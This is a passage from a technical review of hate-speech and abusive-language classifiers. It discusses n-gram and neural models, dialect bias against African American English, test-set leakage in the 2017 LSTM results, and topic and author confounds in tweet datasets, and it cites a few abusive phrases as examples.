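The size of characters' advantage over words probably depends on the site. Yahoo moderated its comments, so commenters had a reason to disguise their words. Mehdad and Tetreault expected words and characters to perform similarly where there is little moderation. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) reports an accuracy of 78.0% for four-character sequences and 77.5% for single words on another dataset.

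The labels may also have favoured n-grams. According to Mehdad and Tetreault, the labels in the 2015 collection came from raters, users who flagged comments, and automatic detectors of abusive patterns. A classifier that relearns those patterns is scored as correct when it agrees with the older detectors.

### What the parser adds

In "Jews are lower class pigs", an example from Nobata and colleagues, three words separate the group from the insult, so none of the word pairs ("Jews are", "are lower", "lower class" and "class pigs") contains both. A dependency parser connects each word to the word it grammatically depends on. It attaches both "Jews" and "pigs" to "are", which yields the feature "are–Jews–pigs". Smokey's rules also used a parser, but Spertus chose the relations by hand. Nobata and colleagues' program generated every combination of a word and its grammatical neighbours, and training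 set the weights. Some of the combinations replace a word with its part of speech, so they can match sentences with different vocabulary.

Syntactic features alone did slightly better than words on News but worse on Finance, and much worse on the 2015 collection. Nobata and colleagues suspected that the Finance comments were noisier, and a parser is likely to make more mistakes on misspelled and unpunctuated text. They did not test the full model without the syntactic features, so it is unclear how much the parser added beyond the n-grams.

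### Comment vectors and a weak baseline

Djuric and colleagues had hoped to get away from word counts altogether. They used paragraph2vec, which learns a vector for each comment together with the word vectors. The program moves along a comment and predicts each word from the five words on either side and the comment's own vector. It first averages these eleven vectors:

v̄ = (v_comment + sum of the ten neighbouring word vectors) / 11

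It then turns the average into a probability for every word w in the vocabulary, where u_w is a second vector that the program learns for each word:

P(w) = exp(v̄ · u_w) / Σ exp(v̄ · u_k), summed over all words k

Training adjusts the vectors so that the words that actually occur become more probable. The comment's vector is used in every prediction, so it comes to represent what the whole comment is about. For a new comment, the program keeps the word vectors fixed and fits only the comment's vector. Words that people use in similar contexts, including disguised words, end up with vectors that are close together. For example, the researchers found "chit" among the nearest neighbours of a censored swearword.

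Logistic regression on these vectors reached an AUC of 0.8007, compared with 0.7889 for a bag-of-words. Weighting the bag-of-words by TF-IDF, which gives rarer words more weight, lowered the AUC to 0.6933.

A year later, Nobata and colleagues got 0.853 from words and word pairs on the same comments, well above both earlier figures. Preprocessing probably explains part of the difference. Djuric and colleagues had converted the text to lower case and removed special characters and stopwords (very common words), so the bag-of-words that their comment vectors had beaten lacked some of the most useful evidence. Removing special characters strips "a$$hole" of the dollar signs that mark it as disguised, and standard stopword lists include "you", which several of Smokey's best rules depended on.

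Nobata and colleagues also trained their own comment vectors, which ranked comments as well as word features did (an AUC of 0.852) but had a lower F1. They outperformed averaged word vectors on all three sets. Among the averaged vectors, those trained on Yahoo comments did better than those trained on news articles, presumably because journalists seldom write like commenters.

### Combining everything, and the comments people dispute

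Combining all the features raised F1 by 0.069 over character n-grams on Finance and by 0.048 on News. On the 2015 collection, it raised F1 by only 0.009 and barely changed AUC, so a website could have used character n-grams alone there with nearly the same results and far less computation.

Nobata and colleagues then tested the system on 2,000 of the comments the three trained raters had labelled, half of them abusive by majority vote. F1 was 0.826, which they call comparable to the other results. The similarity is misleading because high precision is easier when half the comments are abusive. The published precision and recall imply that the system flagged about 17% of the clean comments in this set, against about 1.5% in the 2015 collection. The clean comments may have been harder, or the raters may have applied the guidelines differently from the earlier labellers.

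F1 was 0.839 on comments where all three raters agreed and 0.431 on the 234 where they split two to one. Some of the split comments are hard to judge without the surrounding discussion. For example, "Soak their clothes in gasoline and set them on fire" could be a threat or a remark about getting rid of unwanted clothes.

### A year of new comments

All the scores so far come from models trained and tested on comments from the same period, except perhaps the scores on the 2,000 rated comments. Nobata and colleagues also divided a year of comments into consecutive slices of 20,000 and compared three ways of training. The "original" model, trained on the large Finance or News set, was not retrained. To classify each new slice, they trained a second model on only the slice before it and a third on all the slices before it.

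The third method did best on both sites. By the final slice, its F1 was about 5 points higher than the original model's, although it had trained on fewer comments. Most of the gain came from the first few slices. A model trained on a single slice scored about 5 points below the original model on News and 10 to 15 points below it on Finance, so a small amount of recent data was not enough.

This is good evidence that recent comments are more useful for training than old ones, but weaker evidence that the original model got worse over time. The scores went up and down from slice to slice, and the original data might also have differed from the later slices in other ways, such as how moderators applied the rules.

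In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) removed some of these uncertainties by using 256,173 comments from a large German newspaper, whose moderators had rejected about 6.6% of them. Their features were TF-IDF values for the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs. They built two training sets of equal size, one from November 2018 to November 2019 and the other from the whole period up to June 2020. They tested both classifiers on the same comments from the last eight months. Overall F1 was 0.590 with the older training set and 0.632 with the one drawn from the whole period.

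The gap widened when the pandemic began, from 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.12 in March 2020, as the older classifier's F1 fell to 0.53. "Corona" occurred 3,019 times in March and April but never before the test period, so the older classifier had no weight for it. In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues trained classifiers on four-month blocks and tested them on the others. The classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. They attribute this to news coverage keeping its old vocabulary while adding new words.

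Old words that gain new senses are also a problem. Franzese and colleagues narrowed thousands of candidates on existing lists to 19 words that had clearly gained an insulting sense and kept a harmless one, including "pansy", "scab" and "curry". A word-count model gives both senses of a word the same weight, which reflects whichever sense was more common in the training data.

A contextual encoder can in principle separate a word's senses, but this has not reliably kept its performance from falling on later text. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random splits of several datasets with splits by date. On English tweets from 2013 to 2016, the date split lowered the macro-F1 of a bag-of-words logistic regression from 0.79 to 0.63, and that of RoBERTa, a more extensively trained version of BERT, from 0.83 to 0.66. The later tweets were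 not simply harder, because a language model given only instructions and no training tweets scored higher on them than on the random test set. BERT lost less than the bag-of-words model on Chinese posts (0.01 against 0.05) but more on Italian tweets (0.10 against 0.04).

Newer language models have similar trouble with unfamiliar words. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that, on later posts, most were worse at detecting hate and better at recognising harmless posts. Much of this trend may reflect a change in the data. One small model that never answered "hateful" still improved its F1 on harmless posts from 0.67 to 0.83, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing 341 pairs of sentences that are identical except that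 one uses a recent coinage and the other an older equivalent. GPT-4o, the most accurate model on the Reddit posts, classified the two sentences differently in 9% of the pairs.

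## Tweets collected with a slur lexicon: the Davidson study of 2017

Yahoo's trained raters agreed well on which comments were abusive, but much less on the kind of abuse. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) addressed part of this second problem by separating hate speech from language that is only offensive. They argued that much of the earlier training data had mixed the two, so classifiers would label many people who merely swear as hate speakers. Their dataset of about 25,000 tweets became one of the most widely used in the field. In 2019, researchers found that classifiers trained on it penalised African American English.

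### What a slur lexicon finds

Hatebase is an online list of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users who had tweeted them. They downloaded those users' timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term.

At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. They told the workers to consider the context and not to treat any single word, however offensive, as proof of hate speech.

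By majority vote, the coders labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech, 76% offensive and 17% neither. They unanimously labelled only 1.3% hate speech. A filter that labelled every tweet containing a Hatebase term hate speech would therefore have had a precision of about 0.05 on this sample. Most of its false alarms would have been swearing and sexist insults, but the list also includes ordinary words such as "charlie" and "bird".

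The study cannot measure the filter's recall because every tweet in the sample contains a listed term, which excludes hateful tweets without one. Davidson and colleagues recommend using a short, precise lexicon when one is necessary, and they published a reduced version of Hatebase for this purpose.

### A high score and a weak class

The classifier's main features were TF-IDF values for runs of one to three words, computed after the program lowercased the text and reduced words to their stems. Runs of part-of-speech tags (such as determiner, adjective, noun) added some information about grammar. Two readability formulas estimated each tweet's reading difficulty, and a lexicon designed for social media scored its sentiment. The remaining features included counts of characters, words and syllables and indicators for hashtags, mentions, retweets and links.

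The researchers shortened this long list by fitting a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. They then compared five kinds of classifier. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine did best, and they chose logistic regression because its probabilities are easier to examine. They trained a separate model for each class against the other two and assigned each tweet to the class with the highest probability.

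The overall F1 was 0.90. For the hate class, however, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61:

F1 = 2 × 0.44 × 0.61 / (0.44 + 0.61) = 0.51

The overall score is high because few of the tweets are hateful. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, count 1,430 hateful tweets in the public version of the dataset, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that are neither. Davidson and colleagues emphasise that the classifier mistook only 5% of the offensive tweets for hate speech, but that is about 960 tweets, more than the roughly 870 hateful tweets it caught.

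Even an F1 of 0.51 may be too high. The researchers trained the final model on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. If the published scores come from that step, they partly reflect how well the model fitted its training data. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) avoided this problem in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, where they trained a logistic regression on word n-grams alone and tested it on a held-out fifth of the tweets. Precision for hate speech was 0.32, recall 0.53 and F1 0.40.

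### Slurs without hate, and hate without slurs

The classifier was most confident about tweets with several racist or homophobic slurs, and it often missed hate speech that contained none. One user claimed that anyone who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had "no right to be alive in the US" and called such people "filth". The tweet contained no slur for a particular group, and the classifier labelled it neither hateful nor offensive. The classifier also had trouble with rarer kinds of hate speech, such as one user's wish to see Chinatown bulldozed.

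Many of the false alarms were tweets that used offensive words casually. Some users were quoting rap lyrics. Others used the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which is common among African Americans as a friendly or neutral term. The classifier also misclassified a tweet praising an actor that included the words "As a gay man it's awesome to see an openly queer actor", presumably because "gay" and "queer" often occurred in abusive tweets.

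Some of the apparent errors were mistakes by the coders. They had labelled as hate speech a tweet that used a sexist insult to complain about curiosity, perhaps because they thought "curiosity" was a person, and another that called for a boycott of the "racist" team name "Redskins". The study's definition covers insults to any group, but the coders tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive, and a classifier trained on their labels learns the same distinction.

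Kwok and Wang had reported similar faults in *Locate the Hate* (2013). They trained a classifier to separate racist tweets about black people from other tweets, and it was right 76% of the time. According to Davidson and colleagues, Kwok and Wang found that offensive words were the reason for 86% of the "racist" labels.

Warner and Hirschberg (2012), in *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web*, studied antisemitism in 1,000 paragraphs that mentioned Judaism or Israel. They treated the task as determining a word's sense, since "jew" appears in both hateful and harmless text. Their best classifier used only 13 single words and had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.60. The strongest word was "television", because the paragraphs contained many conspiracy theories about the media. Adding features for neighbouring words and parts of speech, which should have helped to distinguish the senses,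 lowered F1 from 0.63 to 0.47, perhaps because there were so few training examples.

The classifier wrongly flagged "What do knowledgeable jews say?" and missed a paragraph that cast doubt on the Holocaust without using a slur. Many of the antisemitic websites the researchers examined contained few insults and presented their claims in scholarly language.

Warner and Hirschberg also recognised that people sometimes use a slur for their own group without hostility. But they counted the slur as hateful when they could not identify the speaker and the text gave no other clue. On Twitter, where coders usually see only the text, such a rule disadvantages speakers who use these words among themselves.

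### The penalty for African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, which many African Americans and some other people use. Words that outsiders consider rude can be neutral in it. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English consider both sentences harmless.

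Both 2019 studies estimated dialect with a model that other researchers had built from tweets with known locations and census data. The model learned which words are typical of areas with different racial compositions, and uses them to estimate how likely a tweet is to be in African American English. On Davidson's dataset, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and −0.06 with "hate speech", so the problem was mainly in the offensive class.

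Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network that used GloVe vectors. On held-out tweets from the same dataset, it labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its accuracy was still higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because coders had called most of those tweets offensive. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured African American English.

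Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber measured the disparity on tweets from outside the dataset. They selected users who wrote mostly in one of the two dialects, drew repeated samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and counted the labels. Their n-gram classifier labelled 4.9% of the tweets by users of African American English as hate speech, compared with 1.9% for the white-aligned group. The rates for "offensive" were 17.3% and 6.5%. They made 11 such comparisons across classifiers trained on five datasets, and African American English had the higher rate in nine. The other two concerned racism labels in datasets whose racist tweets were mostly anti-Muslim.

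Nobody had labelled the outside tweets in these comparisons for abuse, so one group's tweets might really have been more abusive. The dialect model could also exaggerate the gap by picking out tweets with the same words that raise the abuse classifiers' scores. Sap and colleagues partly addressed the second problem with tweets from people who had reported their own race in a survey. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5, compared with about 2 when they used the dialect model.

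Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also checked whether a few frequent words explained the result. The "-a" spelling of the n-word occurred in 2.25% of the tweets by users of African American English and 0.15% of the others. Among tweets that contained it, the classifier labelled 58% of those in African American English as hate speech, against 65% of the others. Judging by the published rates, this word and one common sexist insult account for about two fifths of the gap in hate labels and about a fifth of the gap in offensive labels. Other vocabulary probably accounts for much of the rest.

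Classifiers could have learned this association from both the sampling and the labelling. Some Hatebase terms are common in African American English, so the search returned many tweets in that dialect, often containing words that coders considered offensive.

Sap and colleagues had new crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets to test whether information about the author affects the labels. When workers saw only the text of tweets in African American English, they said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The share fell to 33.1% when they also saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the author's likely race. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid appearing prejudiced, but the experiment shows that labels depend on what workers know about the author.

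### Whether encoders removed the disparity

An encoder represents a word according to the sentence it appears in, so it could in principle learn when an offensive word is used in a friendly way. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, fine-tuned BERT on Davidson's dataset and reported an F1 of 0.92 for their best version. They call this a macro average, but it matches an average weighted by class size, and the macro-F1 calculated from their confusion matrix is 0.75. BERT labelled only 42 of the 142 hateful test tweets as hateful and 90 as offensive.

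| Held-out tweets from Davidson's dataset | Word n-grams, 2019 | BERT, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, hate | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Recall, hate | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| F1, hate | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| F1 weighted by class size | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The two experiments used different test tweets, so small differences between their results mean little. BERT wrongly labeled fewer tweets as hate speech but missed more actual hate speech, and its F1 for that class was no better than the n-gram model's.

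The disparity between dialects also remained. Mozafari and colleagues selected tweets by the same dialect criteria as the 2019 study, but averaged BERT's probabilities instead of counting its labels. They then tried to reduce the disparity by giving some training tweets more weight. For example, if a word pair occurs in nine offensive tweets and one harmless tweet, counting the harmless tweet nine times would reduce the share of its occurrences in offensive tweets from 90% to 50%. Their program searched for small weights that made word pairs less predictive of any one class.

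| Classifier | Class | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Word n-grams | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| BERT | Hate | 5.8% | 2.6% | 2.2 |
| BERT | Offensive | 36.0% | 14.3% | 2.5 |
| BERT, reweighted | Hate | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| BERT, reweighted | Offensive | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.8 |

Reweighting reduced the ratios but lowered F1 on Davidson's test tweets from 0.91 to 0.86. The test tweets came from the same keyword search as the training tweets, so the associations that reweighting weakened had helped the classifier score well on them. The lower F1 therefore does not necessarily mean that the classifier became worse at recognising abuse.

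Individual words still strongly influenced BERT. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained it on Davidson's dataset and on another Twitter dataset. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets in African American English with milder words of similar meaning. This reduced the share that BERT classified as hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30%, whereas the four kinds of grammatical pattern they studied made little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swear words but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements.

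RoBERTa had the same problem. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, fine-tuned a large version on the second dataset that Harris and colleagues used. It classified 94% of the test tweets correctly, but flagged 65% of the harmless ones that contained swear words. They tried training methods that discourage reliance on particular words or dialects, and others that remove training tweets that are too easy to classify. The resulting models still flagged tweets in African American English disproportionately.

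Training on corrected labels produced a less biased model than the other methods did. Zhou and colleagues took tweets in African American English that coders had labeled toxic and used GPT-3 to translate them into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They present this only as a proof of concept, since the new labels depend on the quality of both the translation and the classifier.

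Other researchers have had some success without relabelling. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) combined a general classifier with one specialised in African American English, which substantially reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Iftimie and Zinn (2025) found in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* that simple corrections could also help RoBERTa, but that success depended heavily on how they put together the training data.

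Some models in use still lack such corrections. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used public model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, looked for the underlying fault in eleven languages by testing five systems, from a keyword list to two current language models built for moderation, on harmful sentences and harmless ones that resembled them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two less well than an individual native speaker did. They do not think more data alone would solve the problem, because English has more training data than any other language and classifiers still misread one of its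 dialects.

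## The near-perfect scores of 2017 and why they did not hold on new data

For a few years between the word-count models and the encoders, researchers used neural networks built on static word vectors. The best-known result from these networks, from 2017, is an F1 of 0.93 on about 16,000 tweets. Two years later, researchers at the University of Chile traced much of that score to a mistake in the testing procedure. When they corrected it, macro-F1 was 0.73, and on tweets from another dataset it was 0.48.

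### The Waseem and Hovy tweets

The tweets come from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* by Waseem and Hovy (2016), who first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms used about minorities. From the results they chose 17 search terms and noted a few prolific users. The terms included "feminazi", "immigrant", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", for the Australian cooking show My Kitchen Rules, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. In two months they collected 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

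They worked from a list of 11 criteria. A tweet counted as offensive if, for example, it used a racial or sexist slur, stereotyped a minority or supported a hashtag such as "#BanIslam". An ambiguous tweet on one of these topics also counted if it contained an offensive screen name, so some labels depended more on the topic and the name than on what the tweet said. A gender studies student reviewed the labels, and agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84. Most disagreements were about sexism, such as whether "It's not just you, Kat", addressed to a contestant, singled her out as a woman.

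Logistic regression on runs of up to four characters reached an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.65 on words. The strongest indicators of racism were fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim", and those of sexism included fragments of "sexist" and the name "Kat". Waseem and Hovy noted that the most frequent words in the racist tweets are words people need to discuss Islam at all. Their data included the harmless statement that "banning Muslims from entering doesn't solve anything".

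By 2019 this was by far the most used dataset for detecting abusive language, according to *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019). The paper that introduced the dataset won a Test-of-Time award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. Its first author now works at the University of Edinburgh under the name Zeerak Talat. The university credits the paper with helping to introduce hate speech detection to language researchers, in *Informatics research recognised with two ACL Test of Time Awards* (2026).

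### An LSTM with boosted trees

Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, tried several neural networks on these tweets. The most successful system began with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, here a list of 50 numbers. At each word it computes three "gates", lists of values between 0 and 1, from the word's vector and its own previous output. The gates control what happens to each number in the memory:

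new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

An LSTM can store information about the word "not" and use it when processing "human", which an average of word vectors cannot do. After the last word, a final layer turns the LSTM's output into probabilities for "racist", "sexist" and "neither". Training adjusts both the gates and the word vectors, which started as random numbers in the best system.

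Badjatiya and colleagues then kept only the word vectors that the LSTM had learned. They averaged the vectors of the words in each tweet and gave the average to gradient-boosted decision trees. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs.

| Method | F1, weighted by class size |
|---|---|
| Character n-grams, logistic regression | 0.753 |
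| TF-IDF, support vector machine | 0.816 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors, boosted trees | 0.801 |
| LSTM alone, random starting vectors | 0.804 |
| Convolutional network alone, GloVe starting vectors | 0.839 |
| LSTM vectors from a GloVe start, boosted trees | 0.848 |
| LSTM vectors from a random start, boosted trees | 0.930 |

The LSTM alone did slightly worse than TF-IDF, and the best network without trees, a convolutional one that looks for telling phrases in short windows of words, was only 0.02 better. Oddly, the large gain came from a step that discards word order, as TF-IDF does, and it depended on starting from random vectors, although GloVe's vectors were trained on two billion tweets and should have held far more information about words.

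Badjatiya and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of several words as evidence that the vectors had adapted to the task. The word "muslims" is close to "christians" and "hindus" in GloVe, but in the learned vectors it was close to "terrorist", "pedophile" and "murder". A tweet that merely mentioned Muslims would therefore have had an average vector closer to those of the racist tweets.

### How test tweets got into the training

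In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete traced the 0.93 to the program code. They downloaded the tweets again in late 2018, when 14,949 were still available, and ran the original procedure. This reproduced the published result, with a macro-F1 of 0.931.

The procedure had two phases, and only the second used cross-validation. In the first, the LSTM learned its word vectors from all the tweets and their labels. In the second, the trees were trained without the labels of the test tweets, but the word vectors they took as input already contained information from those labels.

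Suppose a racist test tweet contains a hashtag that occurs in no other tweet. The hashtag's vector starts at random, and training changes it only through this tweet's label, "racist". The trees have learned from the other tweets what vectors look like after such a change, so they can infer the test tweet's label from the hashtag's vector. This information doesn't exist for a new tweet, because nobody has labeled it beforehand.

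When Arango and colleagues learned the vectors from the training tweets alone and changed nothing else, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.70 for racism and from 0.89 to 0.61 for sexism, and macro-F1 fell to 0.731. Weighted by class size, as in the original paper, the corrected F1 was 0.807, slightly below the 0.816 that Badjatiya and colleagues had reported for a support vector machine using TF-IDF, a weighted word count.

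They found a different leak in a 2018 system by Agrawal and Awekar, which used two LSTMs that processed each tweet in opposite directions. Hateful tweets were the smaller class, so the program put three copies of each into the dataset. Oversampling is a common remedy for class imbalance, but the program did it before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets.

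If each copy has a probability p of going into the test set, the probability that a hateful tweet ends up on both sides is

3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p)

With p = 0.15 this is 0.38. Arango and colleagues use this figure as the recall of a hypothetical program that flags a test tweet only if it also occurs in the training set. They calculate a macro-F1 of 0.66 for this program, which does not analyze language at all. Their estimate understates the problem, because recall concerns only the copies in the test set. Such a copy has no duplicate in the training set only if both other copies are also in the test set, and the probability of that is 0.15², or about 0.02. The program's recall would be 0.98 and its macro-F1 about 0.99. When Arango and colleagues split the data before copying, the macro-F1 of the real system fell from 0.945 to 0.796.

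### Another dataset

Even the corrected scores come from in-dataset testing. For a cross-dataset test, Arango and colleagues trained both systems on all the Waseem and Hovy tweets and applied them to 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a research competition on detecting hatred of women and immigrants. About 42% of those tweets were hateful.

| Training and test data | Badjatiya's method, macro-F1 | Agrawal and Awekar's method, macro-F1 |
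|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, with the leak | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Waseem and Hovy, leak removed | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| Waseem and Hovy, no author on both sides | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| Trained on Waseem and Hovy, tested on SemEval | 0.475 | 0.472 |
| Trained on the mixed set with capped authors, tested on SemEval | 0.516 | 0.541 |

The task in the first two rows includes distinguishing racism from sexism. In the other rows it is only to distinguish hateful tweets from harmless ones, which should be easier. Always answering "harmless" would give a macro-F1 of 0.37 on SemEval, so 0.475 is a poor result. Badjatiya's method found only one in eight of the hateful tweets on SemEval, although 69% of the tweets it flagged were hateful.

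Other models of the period did no better. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues found in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) that models with a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.86 on their own data fell to between 0.11 and 0.51 on other datasets. Some of this drop occurs because the datasets label hate speech differently. Waseem and Hovy counted any racial or sexist slur, whereas the SemEval guidelines excluded language that was merely offensive. The rest of the drop has at least three causes, which produce different kinds of error.

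### Missing vocabulary

Models that work with whole words tend to miss hateful posts containing words they have never seen. Yin and Zubiaga cite an error analysis of several models with pretrained word vectors, in which rare or unknown words occurred in 30% of the missed Wikipedia comments and 43% of the missed tweets.

Abusive posts seem especially likely to contain words missing from the vocabulary. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) found that, in samples of Wikipedia comments, such words made up 12% of the words in abusive comments and 4% in the others. But this share did not predict how well a classifier would do. In a second collection, comments mentioning "Trump" had more unknown words than comments on a wide range of controversial topics, yet F1 for abuse was higher on the "Trump" comments, at 0.39 against 0.29.

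The low recall on SemEval fits this explanation. Badjatiya's best system had learned all its vectors from some 15,000 tweets, many of them about Islam or a cooking show, so it had no useful vector for a word that occurred only in tweets about immigrants. But a model can also miss a hateful tweet even if it has a useful vector for every word, when those words never appeared in hateful tweets during training. The published scores do not separate these two kinds of miss.

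### Topic words that stand in for hate

The opposite error, the false alarm, is easier to trace. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the Waseem and Hovy tweets by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often tweets with a word are abusive with how often tweets in general are:

PMI(word) = log [P(abusive | word) / P(abusive)]

The top of the list included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Many of the collected tweets discussed whether women should commentate on football, and most people who raised the subject said women should not. In a dataset of tweets that other researchers sampled almost at random, nearly all the top words were swear words, slurs or insults.

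A small invented example shows what a linear classifier does with such data. Of 1,000 training tweets, 100 contain "football" and 90 of those are hateful. Another 20 contain "inferior", of which 16 are hateful. The remaining 880 contain neither word, and 44 of them (5%) are hateful. Since no tweet contains both words, logistic regression can match the share of hateful tweets in each group exactly:

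bias = ln(44/836) = −2.94

weight of "football" = ln(90/10) − bias = 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14

weight of "inferior" = ln(16/4) − bias = 1.39 + 2.94 = 4.33

The classifier gives the harmless sentence "Watching football with my sister" a score of z = −2.94 + 5.14 = 2.20, which is a probability of 0.90. It gives the hateful sentence "Women are inferior" a lower score, z = 1.39, which is a probability of 0.80.

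Testing on held-out tweets from the same dataset would not expose this. With the same proportions, the classifier flags 120 tweets in 1,000, and 106 of those are hateful. Suppose a second collection is the same except that only five of its 100 football tweets are hateful. The classifier still flags 120 tweets, but only 21 are hateful.

| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 150 | 65 |
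| Flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Flagged and hateful | 106 | 21 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Recall | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

If the classifier had been trained on the second collection, the weight of "football" would have been exactly zero, because tweets containing "football" are hateful as often as tweets containing neither word.

Wiegand and colleagues ran a real version of this test. They trained the fastText classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, then applied it to 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. FastText averages learned word vectors and passes the average to a linear classifier, so each word in effect has a single weight, as in the example. It labelled 70% of the 500 tweets abusive. The researchers read the tweets and judged that at most 5% were, so even if the classifier caught every abusive one, its precision was at most about 0.07.

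They also measured how much the topic words had contributed to the in-dataset score. Macro-F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.747 when they deleted 25 topic words with no apparent connection to abuse, and to 0.763 when they instead deleted the 17 search terms. Those deletions affected about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The true contribution is probably larger, since the researchers picked the 25 words from only the top 100 on the list. Some search terms were signs of harmless tweets in this dataset, including "Gamergate", the name of an online harassment campaign.

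Narrow searches had similar effects on other datasets. In Warner and Hirschberg's antisemitism data, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words, and almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive texts. Identity terms like this are the most harmful kind of topic word for a classifier to rely on, because the false alarms fall on people talking about their own group.

### A handful of authors

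Waseem and Hovy reported that nine users had written all 1,972 racist tweets, but not how unevenly the tweets were spread among those users. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. Arango and colleagues found that two users had written 65% of all the hateful tweets in the dataset.

Under these conditions a classifier can score well by recognising who wrote a tweet. Arango and colleagues imagine a program that labels every tweet by the most prolific racist user "racist", every tweet by the most prolific sexist user "sexist" and everything else "neither". They report that these two users wrote 96% of the racist tweets and 44% of the sexist ones, and they put the program's F1 at 0.87. Those rounded shares give a macro-F1 closer to 0.84, which is still higher than either neural network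 achieved without its leak.

The networks did not receive user names, but a user's favourite topics, hashtags and phrases can identify that user almost as well. Waseem and Hovy's logistic regression used more direct evidence of authorship, because its n-grams came from the author's profile description as well as the tweet. According to Wiegand and colleagues, two later teams added author information to their classifiers and reported better results, but tested the classifiers only on this dataset.

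To find out how much the networks relied on authors, Arango and colleagues split the tweets so that no author appeared in both the training and the test set. Macro-F1 fell to 0.439 for Badjatiya's method and 0.349 for Agrawal and Awekar's, which found fewer than 4% of the hateful tweets. The test was harsher than a change of authors alone would be, because it also changed the topic. The main racist author was in the training set in all three splits, so nearly all the hateful test tweets were sexist, while much of the hateful training data concerned Islam. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the change of author or the change of topic lowered the scores.

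They then tried to repair the data by keeping at most 250 tweets per class from any user, which left 5,576 tweets, and adding the 1,430 hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. When no user had tweets in both the training and test sets, Badjatiya's method now had a macro-F1 of 0.784 on this mixture. When they trained on the mixture and tested on SemEval, F1 for the hateful class rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for Badjatiya's method and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other method.

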